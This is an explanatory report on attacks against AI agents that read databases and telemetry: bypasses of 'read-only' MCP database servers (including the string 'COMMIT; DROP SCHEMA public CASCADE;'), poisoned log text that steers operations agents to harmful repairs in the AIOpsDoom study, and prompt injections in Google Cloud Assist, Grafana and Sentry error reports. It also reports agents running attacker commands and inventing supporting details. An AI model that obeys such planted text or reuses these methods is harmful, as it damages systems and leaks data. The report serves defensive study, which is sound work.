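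Many teams therefore give the agent a read-only tool. The agent usually reaches the database through an *MCP server*, a program that offers tools such as "run a query" and passes the agent's SQL to the database. "Read-only" can mean several things, which look much the same to the agent but present very different obstacles to an attacker. The tool's description may carry a read-only label. The MCP server may filter the text of each query and reject anything that looks like a write. The server may instead run each query in a *read-only transaction*, a mode in which the database refuses changes. Or an administrator may have given the server a database account that has no permission to write.

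### A query that ended its own read-only mode

In November 2024 Anthropic, which introduced MCP, published a read-only reference server for PostgreSQL, a widely used free database. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how to make the server delete everything in the database.

A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit. It ends with COMMIT, which saves any changes, or ROLLBACK, which discards them. If a transaction begins as read-only, Postgres refuses ordinary changes to the data until the transaction ends. For each query, Anthropic's server opened a read-only transaction, ran the agent's SQL and sent ROLLBACK. A command to delete all the tables failed, as intended, when sent by itself.

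However, the function that the server used to run SQL accepted several statements at once, separated by semicolons. Datadog's researchers sent two:

`COMMIT; DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE;`

The COMMIT ended the read-only transaction, so the second statement ran outside it and deleted the tables. The server then sent its ROLLBACK, and Postgres returned a warning that no transaction was in progress.

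Postgres enforced the read-only mode correctly while it was active. The mistake was letting the query itself end that mode, which made writes possible.

An attacker could exploit this without direct access to the server. Datadog's example is a chatbot that looks up answers in a database. A user tells it that a migration is under way and asks it to run the two statements exactly as written. The model might refuse, but the server would not block the statements if the model sent them.

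A fix of a few lines makes the server send the SQL as a *prepared statement*, which Postgres limits to a single statement. A COMMIT can still end the transaction, but no other statement can follow it, and the server discards the connection afterwards.

Getting the repair to users took much longer. A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the first release. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintained its own copy of the server, released a corrected version on 9 April, the day it received the patch. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, along with other servers it considered unready for production. It deprecated the server on 10 July, but the package that people downloaded still contained the flaw. When Datadog published its account in August, people were still downloading that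 package about 21,000 times a week.

As with Log4j, download counts are a poor guide to how many copies were running, but developers do build on reference code even when its authors advise against it. The security company Trend Micro found an SQL flaw in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, another database. Developers had copied that project more than 5,000 times, although Anthropic had said it was not for production use.

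### Filters that missed a way to write

Many other servers inspect the query before they pass it on. In July 2026 Maximilian Hildebrand, an independent penetration tester, published tests of such servers. Vivek (2026) reports in *MCP Servers for SQL* that Hildebrand got past the read-only protection of 14 of them, including MariaDB's official server. Vivek runs a company that sells database dashboards, and he misdates Datadog's study by eight months, so the details deserve some caution. However, other researchers and suppliers have documented cases that fit the three types of failure he describes.

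One type of flaw is an incomplete list of forbidden commands. Some filters blocked the obvious write commands but overlooked SET, which in some databases can change a user's password. AWS reported in *CVE-2026-85787*, a security bulletin of 4 September 2026, that gaps in its own Postgres server's list let crafted SQL modify data despite the read-only restriction.

Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a worse flaw in the same server. The server's default read-only mode allowed COPY ... TO PROGRAM, a Postgres command that exports data by sending it to another program on the database's machine. An attacker could use it to run operating system commands there. Postgres treats this command as an export and permits it even in a read-only transaction, so Anthropic's method would not have blocked it either. The attack worked only if the customer ran its own Postgres server and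 had given the MCP server's account administrator rights or the specific right to run programs.

In both cases the attacker did not have to log in, because he could place the SQL in content that the MCP server would process while a legitimate user was working with it. In the second case, excessive privileges allowed the injected command to reach the operating system. Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws.

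A list of forbidden patterns can also fail when it contains the right words. AWS's server for MySQL, another database, searched queries for such patterns. SQL lets a comment replace the space between two words, but the filter did not treat the comment as a space. Lutra Security's *Incomplete list of disallowed inputs in awslabs mysql-mcp-server* (2026) reports that attackers could use this to run commands that read and write files.

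Other tools failed because they checked only part of the query. A tool in ExecuteAutomation's server checked only that the query began with "select". A second statement could follow after a semicolon, according to OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, had a tool named "run_sql_readonly" that combined this check with a list of forbidden words. Sawicki, in *CVE-2026-48774*, got past both by putting RENAME TABLE after a harmless SELECT. Vivek also mentions queries that hide a write behind a WITH clause. In Postgres, a single statement that begins with WITH can delete rows in one part and select them in another, so checking for a second statement is not enough.

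In the remaining type, the tool builds the SQL itself. It might ask the agent only for a customer's name and paste it into a ready-made query. If the "name" contains SQL, the database may run that too. The remedy, which programmers have known for decades, is to send the value separately from the query so that the database never interprets it as part of the command.

Agents make the older problem harder. Datadog Security Labs observes that developers of ordinary applications would never let a user supply a whole query, since that is what an SQL injection attack achieves. But a database agent's tool is meant to accept whole queries. The developer of a filter then has to anticipate every way that SQL and its many extensions can cause a change, because an attacker needs to find only one that the developer missed.

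Better filters parse the query to work out its structure, as the database would, and accept only forms known to be harmless. This is safer than searching for words, but code outside the database still makes the decision. Forkast reports a flaw in the restricted mode of Postgres MCP Pro, a popular server. That mode was intended for production use, and it appealed to operators because they would not need a separate read-only account.

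### The label and the approval prompt

The developer of a server sets MCP's "readOnlyHint" label. The label only helps the client, the program that runs the agent, decide whether to ask for approval, and it involves no check of the query itself.

According to Model Context Protocol, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered while his colleagues were designing the flag how a client could use it "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, thought clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), still makes distrust the default but lets clients decide which servers to trust.

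ChatGPT's developer mode uses the read-only hint to determine which tool calls need the user's confirmation. VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode* reports that ChatGPT treats tools with the hint as read-only and all others as able to write. By default, it asks the user to confirm every write, and the user can first inspect exactly what the tool will receive. The user can also have ChatGPT remember the answer for the rest of the conversation.

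Treating unlabelled tools as dangerous is sensible, but many servers don't label their tools, so users may face prompts for harmless reads and learn to click through them. Model Context Protocol reports that, in practice, most clients trust a server simply because somebody installed it. Some developers of autonomous agents consider the prompts a nuisance and rely on sandboxes instead.

A developer can label a tool read-only in good faith and be wrong. Anthropic's programmers intended their Postgres tool to be read-only and could have labelled it that way. A client that skipped the approval prompt because of the label would have run COMMIT and DROP without asking anyone. The specification says there "SHOULD" always be a person who can refuse a tool call, and a person who saw COMMIT and DROP in a query might have refused it. But someone who has already approved many SELECT queries that day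 may not read the next one closely.

### Who enforces the restriction

| Meaning of "read-only" | Who enforces it | What an attacker must defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the tool | Nobody; the client may use it to decide whether to ask the user | Nothing, if the tool can in fact write and the client skips the prompt |
| Filter on the query text | The MCP server | The filter, with one harmful query that it accepts |
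| Read-only transaction | The database, until the transaction ends | The transaction, by ending it early or using a harmful command that it permits |
| Account without write rights | The database, for every statement | The database's own permission checks, or an administrator's mistake in setting them |

A restricted account is the strongest of these because it does not depend on recognising a dangerous query. If an attacker gets a DELETE past the filter and out of the transaction, Postgres still checks whether the account may delete from that table. AWS's two Postgres bulletins call a restricted account "the strongest control". AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), which covers the MySQL server, describes the read-only mode as "a best-effort safeguard" and the account's permissions as the effective boundary.

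For read-only access, AWS recommends giving the MCP server its own account, with permission only to connect and to run SELECT on the parts of the database the agent needs. It also recommends making the account's transactions read-only by default. This helps prevent accidental writes, but a Postgres session can switch the default off, so the main protection is the account's lack of write permissions. AWS also recommends keeping the filter, since it may stop an attack that a badly configured account would allow.

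To set up a separate database account for the agent, an administrator has to create it, decide which tables it may read and revise the list when the database changes. Giving the MCP server the login that the company's main application already uses takes a minute, and the agent works just as well. The server's read-only mode also makes this shortcut look safe.

### What a read-only account still allows

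As with the Kubernetes permission, an administrator has to check what the account can do, not only what its permissions are called. In Postgres, a SELECT can call functions, and some functions do more than read data. Liran Tal, who reported the ExecuteAutomation flaw, started a query that would run for five minutes. He then found its process ID with one SELECT and ended it with another, which called `pg_terminate_backend`. OSV classifies this as a way to deny service to other users.

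A restricted account reduces the danger, because Postgres does not let an ordinary account end other accounts' sessions. But if everyone who uses a chatbot shares one account, any of them can interrupt the others' sessions.

Functions written by a company's own programmers can be riskier. Postgres normally runs a function with the caller's permissions, but one marked SECURITY DEFINER runs with its owner's. An account that cannot change a table directly may therefore be able to change it by calling such a function. *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check* identifies this as a gap that remains even when a server parses SQL properly. An administrator can close it by revoking the account's permission to call the function, but has to know that the function exists.

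Datadog Security Labs found another problem that a restricted account would not have prevented. Anthropic's server kept database connections open and reused them for later queries. Without write permission, an attacker could end the transaction and set the connection's query time limit to one millisecond. Later queries on that connection, including other users' queries, failed if they took longer. The corrected server avoids this by discarding each connection after one use.

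Reused connections can also expose data. Some companies keep several customers' records in the same tables and use a session setting to control whose rows a query returns. Vivek warns that if the setting outlasts the query, the next customer to get that connection may see the previous customer's rows.

Blocking an agent from writing to a database does not stop it from revealing data it is allowed to read. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that the security company General Analysis devised against an agent using the MCP server of Supabase, a database host. A developer asks the agent to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains hidden instructions from a customer. The agent's account bypasses the rules that limit which rows a user may see, so the agent can read far more than the tickets.

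Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. A read-only account can reduce the agent's access to private data if the administrator limits which tables and rows it can read. The agent is still exposed to untrusted text in the tickets, and the account prevents it from sending data out only by writing to the database. An agent with a SELECT-only account and an e-mail tool can still e-mail the customer list to a stranger.

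## An experiment in steering AI operations agents through poisoned telemetry

An administrator can withhold write permission from an agent that only answers questions about a database, but an agent that repairs systems needs that permission, so misleading input can do much more harm. Vendors use the term *AIOps*, short for AI for IT operations, for products that diagnose faults and recommend or carry out repairs, such as the AWS and Microsoft agents described earlier.

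In August 2025, researchers from RSAC Labs and George Mason University showed that an outsider could often choose the repair an AI operations agent makes. Their paper, *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), describes an attack that needs no account, stolen password or flaw in the logging software. The final version appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference.

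### How an outsider's text gets into the log

The attacker in the study is a stranger on the internet who cannot edit the logs and does not know which agent or model the target uses. The attack requires the target to have a public interface, such as a website, and at least one kind of telemetry that includes something visitors send.

An attacker can insert text into telemetry most easily by causing errors, because developers usually log an error together with the input that caused it. If a visitor to a social network tries to follow a user who does not exist, the server may log the name he typed. If he requests a missing page, it may log the address and the page he claims to have come from. Engineers need these details to find the fault, but the visitor can put a sentence in any of them.

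The researchers automated the attack in a tool called AIOpsDoom. The attacker first scans the target to learn what server software it runs, and a language model writes text suited to that software. A crawler then browses the site and records the requests that accept input. Finally, a *fuzzer*, a program that sends malformed input to provoke errors, repeats those requests with the text in the form fields, cookies, headers and addresses. It tries them all because the attacker cannot know which ones the server logs. In one run against a social network, 120 requests left the text in 29 telemetry records.

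The planted text gives a false technical cause that would explain the errors and a repair that would fix that cause but weakens the system. It reads like a note from a colleague who has already solved the problem, and it does not tell the agent to ignore its instructions.

The flood of errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent, so the attacker supplies both the problem and the explanation for it. Similarly, a burglar could jam a shop's front door and leave a note that blames the lock and recommends his accomplice as a locksmith.

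### The 180 trials

The researchers used AIOpsLab, a collection of test systems for operations agents. They attacked three applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They tested two types of agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash also supervises its own workflow and considers past failures. Both could read telemetry and run commands, and each ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

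The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three repairs: adding a software source he controlled, replacing a program with an older version that had known flaws, or weakening a security setting, for example by switching health checks to an unencrypted connection. The three repairs brought the number of combinations to 36, and the researchers ran each five times. More than 100 web errors within a minute triggered the alert.

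An attack counted as successful if the agent's final answer matched the repair the attacker wanted. The scores therefore measure how often the agent chose the harmful repair, not how often someone went on to break into the system. Another model, o4-mini, compared each answer with the attacker's intended repair, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

| Trials | Successful attacks |
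|---|---|
| All | 162 of 180 (90%) |
| Social network | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| Online shop | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Hotel booking | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| Agents using GPT-4o | 86 of 90 (96%) |
| Agents using GPT-4.1 | 76 of 90 (84%) |
| Flash with GPT-4.1, the strongest pairing | 37 of 45 (82%) |

The published totals differ slightly, but not enough to matter. A breakdown in the final version lists 20 failures instead of 18, and *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, by Koetzle and Pasquini, gives an average of 89.2 per cent.

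The hotel service was the hardest target because the attacker's text could reach only the web addresses recorded in its traces. Web addresses replace spaces and some punctuation with codes, which garbled the text. Flash with GPT-4.1 still accepted the garbled text in 9 of 15 trials. The online shop produced a lot of telemetry that the attacker could not influence, so the agent sometimes never saw the attacker's text.

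The attack did not depend on one particular alert. Flash with GPT-4.1 chose the harmful repair in 11 of 15 trials when it inspected the systems on a schedule, without any alert. It did so in all ten trials when failed logins set off the alert on the social network.

The main weakness of the design is that the applications had no real fault. The correct diagnosis was that somebody was sending junk requests. An agent that expected to find a fault had little evidence to weigh against the planted explanation. *SREGym* (2026), a later benchmark for operations agents, treats noise, partial signals and changing conditions as intrinsic to production systems. A real fault might have drawn the agents' attention away from the planted text. But an attacker can wait until nothing else is wrong and try repeatedly. The trials model that attack reasonably well, but they provide little evidence of how planted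 text affects agents when there is also a real fault to find.

### Why a plausible repair worked better than an order

The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections, which attached the harmful repair to stock phrases such as a demand to ignore all previous instructions. They planted these in the same way and ran each one three times against the easiest target, the social network with a ReAct agent using GPT-4o. None succeeded. In just over half of the runs the agent recognised the text as malicious, and in one example it recommended limiting requests from suspicious addresses. In most of the other runs it ignored the text.

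Pasquini and colleagues attribute the difference to how each text fits the agent's task. Developers train models to resist orders to drop their task. But the agent is already looking for a diagnosis and a repair, so it can accept a text that supplies them and still appear to do its job. The log also contained real errors of the kind the text described, so a superficial check would seem to confirm the diagnosis.

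Programs that detect prompt injection had the same difficulty. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every planted text, and DataSentinel, a research detector, caught 15 per cent. The researchers suggest that the first two failed because they were trained mainly on ordinary prose, which doesn't look like telemetry.

False evidence from sources other than logs can also easily mislead models. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a single piece of carefully refined false evidence raised GPT-5's average belief score for false claims to 85.4 per cent.

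The score of zero for standard injections calls for some caution, however. Several of the ten were tricks for getting a chatbot to break its rules, such as asking for a villain's dialogue in a role-playing game, and they make no sense in a server log. The comparison shows that stock phrases fail, but a better-written instruction might work.

The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and reported that this version was too old to support the site's encryption. The version number was correct and had not been in the planted text. In another run, the agent added that the trouble had begun after a recent server restart. An engineer who checked the version number would find it correct and might assume the agent had investigated the rest as carefully.

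Pasquini and colleagues worry that such details would help a harmful repair get past human approval. This is plausible, but they did not test it on engineers. They also say the details are not publicly available, although the same version number appears in the text they generated for the failed-login test. Their method for generating that text starts with a scan from outside.

### Tests on newer models

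The study tested versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so its scores don't describe the agents that companies were deploying in late 2026. GPT-4.1 resisted more often than GPT-4o, which suggests that newer models might do better still. Nobody appears to have published a full replication on newer models, but two studies from 2026 tested similar attacks.

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, placed 32 hostile texts in realistic cloud logs and error reports and asked eight models to investigate. He tested each text five times on each model. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing harmful ran. Shah's setup made the attack easier than in AIOpsDoom, because he wrote the log entries himself and did not have to get text into them through a website.

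Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2 per cent of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five trials but followed a command disguised as a company's standard procedure in all five, the same pattern that Pasquini and colleagues had found.

Claude Sonnet never issued the command the attacker wanted, but in 19.4 per cent of the attack trials it issued some other command that Shah's software classed as dangerous, compared with none of the trials with harmless logs. The classification was crude, but something in the hostile logs apparently made the model act more riskily.

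In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested attacks placed in security logs on one older model, GPT-4o-mini. When the model had to label each log entry as harmless or malicious, explicit orders to ignore its instructions never worked, but text falsely attributed to the security team made it label 68 per cent of the malicious entries harmless. When the model wrote summaries, text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict misled it in 96 per cent of cases. Their strongest defence reduced the average success rate across all attacks from 26.6 to 11.8 per cent.

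Better models reduce the risk, and one model Shah tested resisted every planted command. But an operator who relies on the model alone must retest it whenever the model or the attackers' wording changes. By November 2026, the survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) listed telemetry text that manipulates an agent's choice of tools as a failure mode for designers to guard against.

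### AIOpsShield: replacing outsiders' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, filters the telemetry before the agent reads it. It removes everything an outsider could have written, without trying to recognise which text is hostile.

The operator prepares AIOpsShield before the agent goes into service. AIOpsShield runs the same crawler and fuzzer as the attack, but sends a harmless marker word in place of the hostile text. It then collects all the application's telemetry and searches for the marker. An outsider can fill any field that contains the marker.

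Next, a language model writes a template for each affected type of log line. The template separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary, names each varying part, and marks the outsider's fields as untrusted. AIOpsShield checks the template against five versions of the line, each with a different random string in place of the marker. If the template fails, the model writes another. Telemetry in a strict data format does not need this step, because ordinary code can work out its structure.

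Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares everything the agent requests with the templates. When a line matches, it replaces each untrusted field with a neutral label and passes on the rest. A line that records a failed attempt to unfollow a user goes through these stages (shortened here):

| Stage | Log line |
|---|---|
| Preparation: the fuzzer sends the marker as a user name | `warning: User: CANARY is not registered` |
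| Template | `warning: User: [username, untrusted] is not registered` |
| Attack: the server logs the attacker's "user name" | `warning: User: [false cause and harmful repair] is not registered` |
| What the agent reads | `warning: User: User#12 is not registered` |

The agent still learns that somebody gave an unregistered username, and the full line keeps the time and the error code. The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can tell whether a hundred errors came from one name or from a hundred different names. The original log stays unchanged for engineers.

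The preparation produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel service. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded.

### What the perfect result depends on

Koetzle and Pasquini give three reasons why the defence works: an application produces a limited set of telemetry that is known in advance, the telemetry has a predictable structure, and the agent does not need outsiders' text to do its job. They consider the first two easy to verify, which seems optimistic.

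AIOpsShield has to find every field that an outsider can fill, but the test could not show how well it does this. The preparation and the attack used the same crawler and fuzzer, so the attack would probably miss any page that the crawler missed during preparation. The result shows that replacing the text works for the fields AIOpsShield has found, but an attacker with a different tool or more patience might find a field it missed.

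Pasquini and colleagues reply that defenders have the advantage because they can read the application's source code and add pages that the crawler missed. This is a good argument for the initial setup, if the defender is careful, but a new release may log a new field, so the defender has to repeat the work whenever the software changes. AIOpsShield can also miss text that reaches the log late. For example, a customer's delivery note might appear there only when a nightly program fails to process it, after AIOpsShield has finished looking for its marker.

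The second condition is that every affected line fits a template. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee templates written by a language model, and they recommend checking them by hand. The template they print for the example above does not allow a line break in the user name. If the application logged such a name unaltered, the line would not match, and AIOpsShield as described would leave it unchanged. An operator could withhold all unmatched lines instead, but the agent would then miss any new type of error, which may be what it needs during an incident.

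The evidence that agents can do without text from outsiders is weak. Flash with GPT-4.1 attempted twelve diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each and with no attack, both with and without AIOpsShield. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. But it failed five of the tasks every time under both conditions, so those five could not have shown any loss in performance from using AIOpsShield. All twelve tasks came from two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither fault depended on anything a visitor typed.

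Other faults depend on details that AIOpsShield hides from the agent. Suppose an online shop's checkout fails only for customers with an apostrophe in their surname. With AIOpsShield, the agent would see that certain numbered customers fail every time, but not what their names have in common. An engineer could find the pattern in the original log. A more convincing test would include such faults and measure how much AIOpsShield reduces the agent's ability to diagnose them. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) takes a similar approach to failures in AI agents themselves, removing one kind of signal at a time to see which questions about a failure can still be answered.

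Outsiders' text matters even more in security work, where it may be the main evidence of an attack. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an agent that investigates intruders who touch a decoy storage area. Intruders choose the file names and browser descriptions in its logs. The paper proposes keeping this text but shortening it, separating it from fields the cloud provider fills in, and telling the model to treat it as data. The prototype uses only the provider's fields to link events and does not yet include the other protections.

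Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that such marking only partly helps. When they put each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted, false claims of authority succeeded in 15 per cent of classifications, down from 68. But the forged endings still misled the model in 75 per cent of summaries. A security team therefore has to either withhold some of the evidence from the agent or accept that the evidence can mislead it.

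### What an attacker can convey without words

AIOpsShield hides the attacker's text but not the errors the attacker causes. The agent still sees how many errors occurred, when they began and which part of the site produced them, and the attacker can influence all three.

He could, for instance, wait until the shop installs a new release and then cause a burst of errors. The agent would see that the errors started just after the release and might restore the previous version, as the engineer did in the example at the start of this report. If the new release had fixed a security flaw, this would bring the flaw back. In the study, the attacker was most successful at getting the agent to replace software with an older version, at 93 per cent. The researchers thought this was because that repair looked most like normal practice.

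This kind of attack is much less precise because, without words, the attacker cannot name a software source for the agent to install. He can only make the agent more likely to choose a repair it might have considered anyway. He also needs convincing errors. Requests for random missing pages look like junk, and to cause a burst of real server failures, he has to find something that makes the server fail. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would work. The AIOpsShield test measured whether agents adopted the planted repair, not what they did about the errors.

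An attacker could also exploit the field that records visitors' network addresses. He cannot write a sentence there, so the marker would not appear and AIOpsShield would leave the address visible. If he sends requests from a network that many customers share, an agent that blocks the address will block those customers too.

Restricting the agent's actions only partly solves this. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a security agent that can choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address, stopping a process or disabling a user. Separate software checks the details and writes the command. Such an agent could not add an attacker's software source unless an administrator had prepared a script for that. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may still influence which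 action the agent chooses and its target.

An operator can also check where the errors come from. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who sends false reports that safe software libraries fail and a malicious one works. A coding agent that relies on those reports starts recommending the malicious library without being instructed to. One suggested safeguard is to look for a single source that accounts for most of the bad results. This would catch a careless attacker, but one with many machines could spread the reports across them.

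Older automation has a similar weakness. Many cloud services use an autoscaler, which adds machines when demand rises, so anyone who can create demand can make the customer pay for more machines. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents, noted that automatic repairs can also make an incident worse. But an autoscaler can only add or remove machines, while the agents in Pasquini and colleagues' study could run any command their shell allowed.

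## Log assistants, dashboards and error trackers that passed on an attacker's instructions

Pasquini and colleagues attacked research agents on test systems, but security companies have found the same weakness in commercial products. Tenable reported a case to Google in December 2024, and Noma Security disclosed another in the dashboard software Grafana in April 2026. That summer, Tenet Security published two sets of attacks on agents connected to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare. Each time, an outsider put text into a record by ordinary means, and an AI model later acted on that text.

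All three companies sell security products, so they benefit when a threat looks large, while the suppliers of the affected products have the opposite interest. The four cases were demonstrations, although one ran code at real companies.

### A phishing link in Google's log summaries

Google Cloud rents computers and software services to companies and stores the logs they produce. An administrator who doesn't understand a log entry can press "Explain this log entry", and Google Cloud's AI assistant, Gemini Cloud Assist, writes a summary.

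Tenable's researchers noticed that the assistant worked from the raw log text. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a test in which they sent a web request to a mock victim's program, with instructions for the model in the User-Agent header, where a browser normally identifies itself. Google's logging service stored the header as usual. When the researchers, acting as the administrator, asked about the log, the assistant's summary included the attacker's message and a phishing link meant to steal login details.

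The assistant received each log entry as structured data, with punctuation marking the end of each field. The researchers began their text with that punctuation so that the model would treat the rest as separate from the log entry. An administrator was unlikely to notice, because the screen hid most of what the model had read unless they clicked "Additional prompt details".

Anyone who could reach a customer's public service over the internet could write to the log this way, without an account. Tenable lists ten kinds of Google service that were exposed, including load balancers and file storage. An attacker could send the same text to thousands of customers and wait. The button wasn't the only trigger, since an administrator who asked the assistant why an app was failing for some users would also send it to the logs.

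The assistant could look up a customer's cloud resources, monitoring data and Google's recommendations. Tenable thought it "should be possible" for an attacker to tell the assistant to search for badly configured permissions and put the findings in a link's address, so that clicking the link would send them to the attacker. Tenable reported demonstrating only the phishing link. Its formal advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, rates the risk as medium.

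Google confirmed the finding on 2 January 2025 and announced a fix on 5 March. Log summaries now show links as plain-text addresses that can't be clicked, so the reader can see where they lead. This makes phishing harder, but Tenable reports no other change to Cloud Assist. The model still reads text written by strangers, who may still be able to influence the advice in the summary.

### How displaying an image can send data out

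Browsers load images automatically, without the click that a link requires. A web page normally contains only an image's address, and the browser fetches the image by sending a GET request to that address. The address can include extra text, which the server receiving the request can record. If an attacker gets an assistant to answer with an image whose address points to the attacker's server and ends with the company's sales figures, the browser sends the figures to that server when it tries to load the image.

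An assistant that can only write answers can still send information out if the screen that displays them loads images from any server, because the request for an image can carry data. The HTTP standard counts this request as safe, but its definition of "safe" concerns changes on the server and does not protect data in the request.

Google had already restricted images in Gemini's answers, but Tenable found another way to extract data through a separate flaw in Gemini's browsing tool. The researchers got the model to fetch a page from their server, with a mock user's saved information in the URL. Google has since blocked this method too.

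On 7 April 2026 Noma disclosed an attack it called GrafanaGhost, which targets the AI assistant that Grafana Labs added to Grafana, its tool for building dashboards from metrics and logs. According to Particle.news' *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Lets AI Features Leak Data From Grafana*, the attacker requests a web address containing instructions, which end up in the logs. The attacker can do this without logging in. When the assistant processes those logs, it tries to display an image from the attacker's server, and the image's address contains sensitive data.

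Grafana checked where images came from, but Noma found gaps in the check. The model had some resistance to planted instructions, but Noma overcame it by adding particular keywords that made the model treat the instructions as legitimate, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A person using the dashboard would have seen nothing unusual. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GrafanaGhost Exploit Bypasses AI Guardrails for Silent Data Exfiltration*, Noma describes the data as leaving "disguised as routine image renders".

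Grafana Labs fixed the part of its software that displays images but rejected Noma's description of the danger. Joe McManus, its head of security, told SecurityWeek that there had been "no reasonable way to trigger an exploit". He said the assistant warned the user about the malicious instructions in the logs, and the user would have had to tell it repeatedly to follow them anyway. According to daily.dev, Noma replied that the attack took fewer than two steps and gave the user no visible warning. Grafana Labs also found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, according to Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection*.

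The two accounts contradict each other about whether the assistant gave a warning, and a recording of the test could settle it. They may both be true of different attempts, because a model can react differently to small changes in wording. If McManus is right, few users would have fallen for the attack. Fixing the image check was sensible either way, because the check works even when the model fails to spot the attacker's instructions and the user isn't paying attention.

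### Sentry's public key

An assistant that can only write answers needs a link or an image to do harm, but a coding agent can do harm directly because developers let it run commands on their computers.

Many developers connect such agents to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from its customers' programs. Scripts on a web page run in the visitor's browser, so when one fails, the browser has to send the report. The website therefore gives every visitor a key, which Sentry calls a DSN (Data Source Name), to add reports but not read them. Sentry's documentation describes the key as safe to publish, and it could not be kept secret anyway, because visitors can inspect anything their browsers use.

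Anyone can use a public write key to submit reports, but the key doesn't give them access to the system. As long as only engineers read the reports, a forger could usually do little more than waste their time.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack, which Tenet named Agentjacking, on coding agents that read error reports. The attacker copies a Sentry key from a website and uses it to send Sentry a false error report. The report includes a "Resolution" section, formatted exactly like Sentry's own advice, that recommends running a command. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, mistakes the command for the recommended fix and runs it with the developer's permissions. The command can then access anything the developer can, including cloud login keys and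 private source code.

Sentry's MCP server only retrieved the report, and the agent ran the command with a separate tool. An accurate read-only label on the retrieval tool would therefore have given no warning.

Security software on the developer's computer was unlikely to help either, because it looks for unauthorised behaviour. Here, a developer gave an ordinary instruction to an approved agent, which ran a command it had permission to run. "Every action in the chain is authorized," Tenet wrote, as quoted in Hackread's *Agentjacking*.

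### What Tenet counted

Press reports of Agentjacking repeated three figures, which measure different things.

Tenet found valid keys that would let an outsider send reports to 2,388 organisations. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, Tenet looked for the keys in public code, in the scripts that websites load and in Censys, an index of machines on the internet. Seventy-one of the organisations ran sites among the million most popular. Sentry accepts reports from outsiders by design, but an attack also requires a coding agent that reads the reports and can run commands. Tenet's count doesn't measure how many of the organisations had one. It probably also misses many keys, since Sentry has millions of users.

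The second figure is more worrying. Agents at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion, ran Tenet's test code, a harmless package that Tenet controlled. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that the test requests were labelled as security research and that the package collected limited technical details instead of secrets. Tenet calls this controlled testing, but the agents were working for real organisations that had given them enough freedom for the attack to work, so the test is better evidence than a laboratory trial.

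Tenet reported an 85 per cent success rate with widely used agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* says the rate comes from controlled tests, while Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives it next to the count of real targets. Neither article gives the number of attempts or the results for each agent. The rate doesn't mean that 85 per cent of the 2,388 organisations would have been taken over.

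Tenet also tested the simplest defence, telling the agents in advance to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the code. In an interview with TechSpective (2026), Tenet's chief executive, Barak Sternberg, argued that an agent investigating an apparent fault comes to see the repair as its own conclusion, so a warning about outside data doesn't seem to apply. This is a guess about how the models reason, but it fits Pasquini and colleagues' finding that an instruction presented as a plausible repair can work when a blunt order fails.

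### Why Sentry left the root cause alone

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web, Sentry agreed that the problem was real but would not tackle its cause, which it described as "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for one string from Tenet's test report, but an attacker can avoid such a filter by changing the wording.

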